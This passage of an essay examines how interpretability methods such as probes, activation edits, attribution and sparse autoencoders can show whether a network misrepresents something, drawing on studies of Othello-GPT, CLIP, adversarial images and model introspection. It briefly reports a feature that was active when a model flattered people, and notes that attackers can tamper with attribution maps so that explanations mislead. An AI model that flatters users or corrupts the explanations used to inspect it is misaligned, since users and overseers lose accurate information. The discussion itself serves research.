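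An edit that fails to change the output is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information. Later layers may contain back-up mechanisms that compensate for even a good edit, or the edit may produce a vector so unlike the usual ones that the network behaves strangely.

### Othello, and a tower that moved to Rome

In the classic success, reported in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs. The model was never given the board, but Chalmers recounts that researchers could use probes on its activations to identify whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing.

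The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe read one square as white instead of black. After this change, the model's next moves fit the edited board better than the real one. Chalmers thinks this is stronger evidence than probing alone that the model represents the board's state.

This modify intervention deliberately created an error. The model had been given one game and chose moves that suited another, which is good evidence that it used its encoded board state and that errors in that state could lead to wrong moves. To find a natural misrepresentation, researchers would have to start with a game in which the model chose an illegal move, look for a square where the probe readings differed from the real board, and test whether correcting that square in the activations led the model to choose a legal move. Othello is unusually well suited to such tests because its rules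 determine both the true labels and which moves are legal.

The choice of labels also matters. Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes to recover black and white discs accurately. In a later study from 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, but only the second set matched the way the model had organised its activations.

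Edits to stored facts have given more mixed results. Chalmers describes experiments in which Meng and colleagues (2022) found a middle layer of the language model GPT-J that mattered for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they retrained this layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it still didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called". The edit changed more than one answer, but less than we would expect if the model had a single belief about where the tower is.

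### When a model seems to know a name

Studies of invented answers provide some of the most suggestive evidence of natural misfires. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) sorted athletes, films, cities and songs by whether a language model could state correct facts about them. Using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions, they found some directions that were active for entities the model could state correct facts about, and others that were active for entities it couldn't.

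Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model decline to answer questions about things it knew, while strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about things it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The directions came from a model that had only been pretrained, yet they also affected the chat version, which suggests that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, some internal features push the model towards saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress those features. The model declined to say which sport a made-up person called Michael Batkin plays. But when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known one that he hadn't written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal,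 although the model didn't have the answer.

It is tempting to say that the "known" feature was wrong. But it could have either of two contents.

| What the feature means | Was it right about Karpathy? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| "I recognise this name" | Yes | In later processing, which treats recognition as a licence to answer |
| "I can answer this question" | No | In the feature, or in whatever activated it |

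Suppressing the feature might lead the model to decline, which would be an improvement whether the feature indicates recognition or the ability to answer. If it indicates recognition, though, suppressing it would make a true state false to compensate for a fault later in the processing. The edit makes the state less accurate about recognition and more accurate about whether the model can answer. Harding's modify condition therefore separates the two readings once we choose a label, but it gives no basis for choosing one.

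A researcher could learn more by asking the model many questions about the same people. If the feature is equally active whether the question about Karpathy is easy or impossible, "recognition" describes it better. If it is usually inactive for impossible questions about familiar people, "I can answer this" fits better, and the Karpathy case looks more like an error in the feature itself. The choice also affects the repair, since engineers might leave a recognition feature alone and train the later layers to require more than a familiar name before answering.

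### Reading a state without being able to write it

Researchers can sometimes read information from a state but fail to control the output by changing that state. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model. The model had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal in a small maze described in text. At each step it wrote out its reasoning and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 such decisions.

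They paused the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. This measured how strongly it favoured one move over the others, which they call action decisiveness. Predictions from a non-linear probe on the activations at the final tokens of reasoning (up to 12) correlated with measured decisiveness at 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning and 0.371 for one that used only the position within it.

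Then they tried to change the move.

| Intervention | How often it produced the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with that move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the activations with those from another decision | 0% |
| Replacing all the activations at the last 12 tokens, at the best layer tested | 20.8% |

Changing the text worked much better. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This sentence always switched the model's preference when the model had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would eventually make. At probabilities of 0.95 or more, it switched the preference in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

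The researchers used the probe to measure how decided the model was, but they used the edits to try to change which move it made. Activations might reveal how decided a model is without revealing its move, and changing those activations might not change the move. The probe was also non-linear, while the main steering edit added a single direction. A closer test would have tried to make the model more or less decided, or would have edited a state from which a probe could read the move itself.

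The edits may also have been too local. They changed only the last few tokens of the reasoning, so the later layers could still use the rest of the text. Okcu and colleagues say their results don't show that the information is causally unused, only that these edits didn't reliably control the move. In Harding's terms, a failed edit counts against use only if it changed the information as the later layers read it.

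The same study used another standard of error. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's values from its choices, then measured how much better it could have done by those values, given its decoded beliefs about the maze. They call this shortfall the belief–action gap. On maze states that the probes hadn't seen in training, the gap was 0.316 before the model reasoned and 0.199 afterwards, even though the model's location became harder to decode.

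This comes closer to judging the model by its own standard than a stipulated task does. But the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. A large gap might therefore mean that the values were poorly estimated rather than that the model failed to act on them.

*Language Unalignability* (Hsieh and Lian, 2026) reports a similar result. In nine multilingual models, the activation patterns for Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, resembled those for related languages and others with little training text. But fine-tuning the neurons that seemed specific to particular languages did not clearly improve translation more than fine-tuning random ones. In the cleanest comparison, the average difference was 0.29 points on a standard translation score, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24. Hsieh and Lian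 compared activation patterns instead of training a probe, and changed weights instead of activations, so their experiment is only loosely comparable to Harding's test. They also note that a null result from nine models doesn't show that the two ways of choosing neurons are equally good.

### If any mapping is allowed

Researchers sometimes claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm, which is more ambitious than claiming that a vector represents a property. To test this, they look for an alignment map, which translates activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on two inputs, use the map to transfer one variable's value from the first run to the second, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

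Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as we like. They also showed this in practice, using language models with random weights and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". These models can't do the task, but with flexible enough maps, the transfers still had the predicted effect 100% of the time.

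Roughly, this is possible because different inputs produce different vectors. A very flexible map can identify the input from its vector, compute the algorithm's variables from that input, and output a replacement vector that happens to produce the required result. The map then does most of the computation. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but some networks may organise information in non-linear ways. Without the restriction, the test is trivial, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

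Allowing more maps makes an alignment test easier to pass, because researchers need to find only *one* that works, but allowing more probes makes Harding's test harder, because an intervention must work for *every* plausible probe. If any function could serve as a probe, then for any edit that produced an unusual vector, some probe would match the true labels on all the network's usual vectors but give a confident wrong answer on the edited one. No such edit could then count as a correction.

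Both tests therefore need some limit on how activations may be read. Harding treats her preference for small linear probes as a working assumption that evidence about a particular model could overturn. Until researchers know more about what information the later layers can extract, a claim that BERT misrepresented "waltzes" is relative to both a set of probes and a task.

### Does use bring a norm with it?

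An information theorist can accept every successful experiment here without becoming a normativist. She can say that certain vectors usually occur with nouns and others with verbs, and that the later layers respond differently to the two. When an engineer gives the vector at "waltzes" a value typical of nouns, BERT's output moves towards "grammatical". Her description uses only statistics and causation, with no standard that the vector could violate, and 0.80 is better than 0.30 only according to an answer key that linguists compiled.

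Chalmers's view of Harding's criteria supports this reply. He thinks information and use can help determine what a state represents. The possibility of misrepresentation seems to him more like a test a good theory of content has to pass than another ingredient in the theory.

The reply is correct about use. A thermostat's metal strip switches the heating on, but this causal role doesn't make any of its states right or wrong. The reply doesn't successfully defend the bare information account, though, because the information theorist now relies on how the later layers respond. Mutual information is the same for the original horse unit and the reversed one, whereas an engineer who switches the unit on and watches the output can see that the later layers treat firing as the sign of a horse.

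These experiments still don't give her a reason to prefer "horse" to "horse or cow at night" as the unit's content. If the unit fires at a cow and the network says "yes", switching the unit off will change the answer to "no", whichever content we assign to the unit. Engineers will count that change as a repair if they want a horse detector, but as damage if they want to find large animals in the dark.

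## What feature attribution establishes, and what a feature's label means

When a network classifies a cow at night as a horse, an engineer may want to know what led to that answer. Input attribution divides responsibility for the answer among pixels or words, and internal attribution divides it among features inside the network, such as the horse unit. These shares of responsibility alone don't establish what the network represented the picture as showing.

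### Dividing an output among its inputs

The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the output would change if we changed one input slightly. This sensitivity can differ from how much the input contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a network with a single input in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 and would be 0 if the input were 0.

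Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. The share of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output. In words, we move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, average the gradient along the way, and multiply it by how far input i has moved. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the share is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The shares always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

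Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The factor in the first brackets is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i if we add the inputs in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in the output when we add i.

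Suppose the picture of the cow has two parts, a four-legged outline and a dark background, and we "remove" the darkness by replacing it with daylight. The following network scores for "horse" are made up.

| Parts present | Score for "horse" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Outline only | 0.50 |
| Darkness only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.90 |

1. If the outline comes first, it adds 0.40, and the darkness then adds another 0.40.
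2. If the darkness comes first, it adds nothing, and the outline then adds 0.80.
3. The average for the outline is 0.60 and the average for the darkness is 0.20. Together they make up the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three requirements. The shares and a starting value must add up to the output, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if we change the model so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other inputs. The proof assumes we have already decided what the network outputs when an input is missing.

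The choice of baseline can change how much credit each input gets. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. If the baseline is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid because they come from different comparisons.

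Two methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley method gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. Such disagreements are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

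### Credit for an input the network ignores

Some attribution methods also mix contribution with covariation. Suppose half the pictures in a set show an animal with a mane, and exactly those pictures carry a photographer's watermark. A network outputs 1 if there is a mane and 0 otherwise, and ignores the watermark. We want to explain its output of 1 for a picture with a mane and the watermark.

One way to handle a missing part is to fill it in at random from the other pictures. The average output then stays at 0.5 when only the watermark is known. The mane gets a share of 0.5 and the watermark gets nothing, which matches what the network does.

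The other way is to estimate the missing part from the parts we know. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values this way, as changes in the *expected* output given the known inputs, although they often assume the inputs are independent to simplify the calculation. Since every picture with a watermark has a mane, the watermark alone now raises the expected output to 1. The mane and the watermark get 0.25 each, even though erasing the watermark would never change the network's answer.

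Filling in at random also has a drawback, because it gives the network pictures unlike any it was trained on, such as a mane without a watermark. We may learn little from its responses about how it processes ordinary pictures. But a researcher who wants evidence of use, in Harding's sense, should at least avoid a method that assigns importance on the basis of covariation alone.

### Why a share of the output is not a content

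In the cow example, the darkness contributed 0.20 to the score for "horse". It contributed to a mistake if the network's final state means "horse", but to a correct answer if the state means "horse or cow at night". The calculation is the same in both cases because it uses only the network's scores, not the conditions under which they would be correct.

Integrated gradients has another limit, because it gives the same shares for any two networks that compute the same outputs from the same inputs, however different the networks are inside. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this property essential, and it is reasonable if we only want to divide up the output. But if an engineer reverses the horse unit and adjusts the later layers to compensate, the pixels' shares stay the same, so we can't use them to tell whether the unit's firing or its silence is now the sign of a horse.

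It can also be hard to tell a bad attribution from a bad network. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients highlighted parts of a leaf as well as the cabbage butterfly in a picture. The method may have overstated the leaf's contribution, or the network may have used the leaf to identify the butterfly. They could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the method from errors in the network, or from the effects of feeding the network altered pictures, so they turned to mathematical requirements. Those requirements set a standard for dividing up an output, but not for the states that produced it.

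### Attributing outputs to labelled features

Internal attribution seems more promising, because it mentions the states whose content is in dispute. An early version is the concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To test whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, researchers collect pictures of striped things and random other pictures, and record the activation vectors at one layer. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is the direction that points from the other pictures towards the striped ones. For each picture of a zebra, they calculate

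sensitivity = ∇F(h) · v,

where h is the activation vector and F(h) is the score for "zebra". A positive result means that a small step in the direction v would raise the score. The final measure is the proportion of zebra pictures with a positive result.

This shows that the score is sensitive to a direction, v, that separates the researchers' two groups of pictures. The name "stripes" comes from how they chose the groups. If most of the striped pictures happened to show fabric, v might be a direction for woven texture, and the label would be wrong even though the measured sensitivities would be the same.

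With sparse autoencoders, researchers label the features only after the autoencoder has learned them. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study by Anthropic of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The study's largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only around 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, but Claude itself did the interpreting, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. Other bridges could activate the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, so either the label was too narrow or the unit sometimes misfired.

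He has a different worry about a unit labelled "sycophancy", which was active when the model flattered people. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. If researchers traced a flattering answer to this unit, they might be right that the unit caused the answer but wrong to conclude that the model represented the answer as flattery.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses attribution graphs to trace chains of such features. To build a graph, researchers replace parts of the model with components that compute roughly the same thing using sparse features. They hold some of the model's calculations fixed for a given prompt, so that one feature's influence on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph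 ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

That replacement is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step and that the later layers could apply it to different states. But this evidence came from an intervention, whereas the graph by itself shows how much one feature contributed to another. That contribution is the same whether we label the middle step "Texas" or "things to do with Texas". The researchers chose the labels by looking at what activated each feature and which outputs it promoted.

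A graph also describes the substitute components more directly than it describes the original model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's, as well as its outputs. Anthropic adds a correction for each prompt so that the substitute's outputs match the model's exactly, but the corrections have no labels and could contain steps that the graph leaves unexplained. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

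### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradients passed this test, but the popular method guided backpropagation produced nearly the same maps even with the upper layers randomised.

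They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet some methods gave maps that looked much like those for a properly trained network. These maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector would. Integrated gradients has a related weakness. Its formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture can appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

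Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to internal features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of these models with random weights. A language model then labelled each feature from texts that activated it, and the researchers scored the label by how well it predicted which other texts would activate the feature. In many comparisons, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

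Random layers preserve many of the differences between words, which probably explains this result as well as the success of probes on scrambled networks. A feature that fires at one particular word is easy to label, even in a network that can't do anything with the word. So an accurate label, like a successful probe, doesn't show that a feature helps explain what the network can do.

This way of scoring labels also treats every mismatch between a label and a unit's firing as an error in the label, never as an error by the network. The label "horse" correctly predicts whether the horse unit fires for 870 of the 1,000 pictures, while "horse or cow at night" is correct for 930. A labelling system that maximizes the score will therefore choose the longer label.

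*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) adds a mathematical limit for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its shares for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of its shares for each model. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently varied class, such as ordinary neural networks, no way of using these shares to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The hypotheses might be, for example, that increasing a feature slightly would raise the output, and that it would not.

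An input can receive the same attribution in two models that respond differently when it changes. Suppose one model outputs x and the other outputs 3x − 2x². Both output 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. With a baseline of 0, any attribution method that satisfies completeness must therefore give the input x = 1 a share of 1 in both models. But if x increases from 1 to 1.1, the first output rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.88. The share equals the total change in output from the baseline, so it doesn't determine how the output changes near x = 1.

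The attribution methods in question satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem concerns what we can infer from them. Sarpong and Commey therefore summarise it too broadly as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. A particular network may also be much better behaved than the worst case, so the theorem doesn't imply that attributions are always uninformative. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once we have a definite question about a model, we can often answer it better by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

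### The apple and the iPod

OpenAI trained the model CLIP to match 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. To classify a picture, CLIP takes a list of possible labels and gives each a probability based on how well it fits. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed CLIP a picture of a Granny Smith apple. It gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6% and "iPod" 0.4%. When they attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to the apple, the probability of "iPod" rose to 99.7%.

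Input attribution could confirm that the writing caused the change, but it would not show whether CLIP mistook the apple for a music player. That depends on what CLIP's internal "iPod" state stands for, and the accounts differ on this.

| What fixes the content | What the state stands for | Is it wrong about the apple? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything it covaries with | "An iPod, or the word 'iPod'" | No |
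| What helped during training | Roughly, "text that goes with this picture mentions iPods" | Only if people wouldn't mention iPods in text about such a picture |
| The task of naming the main object | "The main object is an iPod" | Yes |
| The system's own later expectations | Nothing definite, if CLIP forms no expectations that could fail | No |

If training sets the standard of correctness, the state's function depends on how it helped CLIP match pictures with text. Writing in a photograph is often a good guide to its caption. A picture of a shop with "bakery" over the door probably has a caption about a bakery, even if no bread is visible. A state that responded to both iPods and their name would have helped with this matching, so its function might be to indicate that a picture has something to do with iPods. In that case the state was right about the apple, and the error came from using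 CLIP to name objects when the list had no label such as "an apple with a note saying iPod".

Goh and colleagues found individual neurons that fit this description. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and the comic-book character Spider-Man. If we labelled this neuron "spider", most of its responses to the character would count as mistakes. The label "to do with spiders or Spider-Man" avoids this. There is also an independent reason for this label, because a state that groups a thing with its name and associations is useful in a caption-matching network.

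### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. For example, the network might classify a picture of a dog as a horse with great confidence, even though it still looks like a dog to us. An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), complicates the idea that this is a clear case of error.

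1. They took pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of ten kinds of thing, including dogs and horses, and picked a new class for each at random.
2. They altered each picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to the new class.
3. They relabelled the picture with that class, so a dog might now have the label "horse".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

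Most of the training labels looked wrong to a person. The new network still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% after normal training. It could not have learned to do this from the visible objects, because the researchers had chosen the labels at random. It must have learned from the slight patterns they had added, and similar patterns must occur in ordinary pictures of horses.

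So a unit that responds to such a pattern carries information about horses. On the bare information account, its response to the altered dog is correct because the pattern that triggers it is present. Teleosemanticists would disagree with each other here, as they do about the frog. The unit has correctly detected the pattern if its function depends on what the earlier layers developed to respond to, but it is wrong about the dog if its function depends on how the later layers use it to identify horses. For Egan, the network has computed its usual function correctly and failed only at the task we wanted to explain.

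Buckner, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), asks whether such patterns belong to the objects or result from how networks process pictures. He compares them to lens flare, which appears when light interacts with a camera. A flare is not an object in the scene, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun is. Similarly, a pattern could be an artefact and still help with prediction.

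An everyday label such as "horse" may only approximate the best description of the unit, which might refer to a pattern that people have no word for. An engineer who wants the network to recognise horses has good reason to call its response to the altered dog a failure. But it would take more evidence to show that the unit itself misrepresented the dog, because its content may never have been "horse".

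Attackers can also target the explanation instead of the answer. Sarpong and Commey report that small manipulations can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction. A map that highlights the horse is therefore poor evidence if someone had a reason to tamper with it.

### Two meanings or one mistake

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. According to a popular hypothesis, networks represent more features in a layer than it has neurons, so each feature is a direction spread over many neurons and each neuron contributes to many features. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate these features. If one of the resulting features still fires for two kinds of input, it may have a single meaning and sometimes misfire, like the horse vector in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, though researchers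 may conclude that it needs further separation.

Training a larger autoencoder doesn't settle the matter. It may replace the horse feature with one for horses and one for cows at night, but it may also split horses into brown and grey ones. Williams and colleagues note that researchers' choices partly determine how many features they find and how fine-grained those features are. They doubt that a network must have one true division into features, and suggest judging each division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control. If they are right, a split into two features shows that the activation vectors differ in the two cases, but not that the original feature had two meanings.

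The design of the autoencoder can also hide errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain that the method assumes that features are linear directions and that few are active at once. Some versions also discard weak activations, on the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. If the horse feature is only weakly active for cows at night, such a version might remove these misfires from the data and make the label "horse" look more accurate than it is.

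When a state responds to two different things, how much they resemble each other is a first clue to whether one of the responses is a mistake. The dialogue mentions brain cells that seem to respond to the actress Halle Berry, and imagines one responding to an impersonator. The impersonator looks like her, so a cell that stands for the actress could plausibly respond by mistake. The word "iPod" looks nothing like an iPod, so a state that responds to both is more likely to stand for something they share, such as a topic. The case of horses and dimly lit cows is closer to that of the actress and the impersonator, because the two animals look similar.

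Several tests could give stronger evidence.

| Test on the horse feature | Expected result if it means "horse or cow at night" | Expected result if it means "horse" and misfires |
|---|---|---|
| Trace which earlier features activate it | Partly separate routes for the two animals | Much the same route for both, such as a four-legged outline |
| Add good evidence that the animal is a cow | It stays active | It becomes weaker |
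| Examine how later layers use it | They rely on other features to tell the animals apart | They process the cow as a horse |
| Measure its effect on the loss during training | Firing at cows at night lowered the loss | Firing at them raised the loss |

Internal attribution helps with the first test because it can show whether two inputs reach a feature by the same route. For the second, researchers could use a model that takes both pictures and text, and add the caption "a cow photographed at night". They would also have to add this caption to pictures of horses. If the feature became just as weak for clearly visible horses, the model might only be following the caption, as CLIP seems to have followed the written words with the apple.

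The test of training follows the dialogue's advice to look at what an activation vector "has been optimized for". But it depends on the training labels, and some cows may have been wrongly labelled as horses. If training included no cows at night, the test can't be applied. No single row of the table is decisive, but the longer label would be hard to defend if all four results pointed to a misfire.

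### Separating the content from the cue

The tests leave out another possible label, "four-legged outline". If the feature means that, it has one meaning and is right about both animals. The outline is the cue that activates the feature, and we need a reason to think the feature is about more than its cue.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) met this problem in *Can LLMs Introspect?* when they examined claims that language models can detect their own internal states. In a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, researchers told Claude models that a "thought" might be injected, and on some trials added a concept's vector to the activations. The models sometimes reported an injection when there was one, and rarely when there wasn't. But the model's state was also unusual on every trial with an injection, so the reports could have depended on either the injection or the unusual state.

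Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original kinds of trial, but they often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These models' reports are better described as tracking whether something is unusual than whether their activations were altered.

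Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in another experiment, in which researchers had asked models to predict labels derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input word vectors did at least as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels in one version so that they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level achieved by always guessing the most common label. The models' original accuracy could have come from a cue in the text rather than from knowledge of an internal state.

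Singh and colleagues propose that the content we assign to a feature should be distinguishable from the cue that activates it. Suppose that injecting a concept makes an activation vector longer, and that a feature which responds to long vectors leads the model to say that its activations were altered. Researchers should test the feature on long vectors without an injection, and on injections that don't lengthen the vector, to find out whether it tracks injections rather than vector length. Singh and colleagues also look for the feature to generalise in a way that fits its supposed content, and for later processing to use it as information about that content. For instance, a feature that signals abnormal processing should respond to several kinds of abnormality and might make the model hedge its answers. They describe these findings as stronger evidence that could still be misleading.

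To test the horse feature, researchers would need pictures of horses without the usual outline, such as a head looking over a stable door, and pictures of the outline without a horse, such as a wooden cut-out. If the feature fires at the cut-out but not at the head, it tracks the outline, and an information theorist would probably label it accordingly. But a teleosemanticist could reply that it still means "horse" and that the network relies on a poor cue. Similarly, Millikan would say that a frog's state means food, even though the frog can't tell a fly from a moving dot.

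The reply has some force, because every detector relies on some cue. We recognise a friend on the telephone by the sound of their voice, and a good impression would fool us, but our belief is about the friend. If content could never go beyond the cue, the belief would be only about a sound. However, we can also recognise the friend in other ways, and we use the belief to decide what to talk about. The outline feature has only one cue, so the case that it represents horses would have to rest entirely on how later layers use it or on its training.

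The label "horse" is much better supported for a feature that also fires at the head over the stable door, at a mane seen from behind, and at hooves under a fence. These pictures have little in common except that they show horses, so "horse" explains the pattern more simply than a list of shapes. If the same feature fires at a cow at night, and the later layers respond to the cow as they do to horses, the evidence suggests that the network has made a mistake. An engineer should then keep the label and correct the network. With the outline feature, she might do better to change the label and retrain the later layers to rely on more than an outline.
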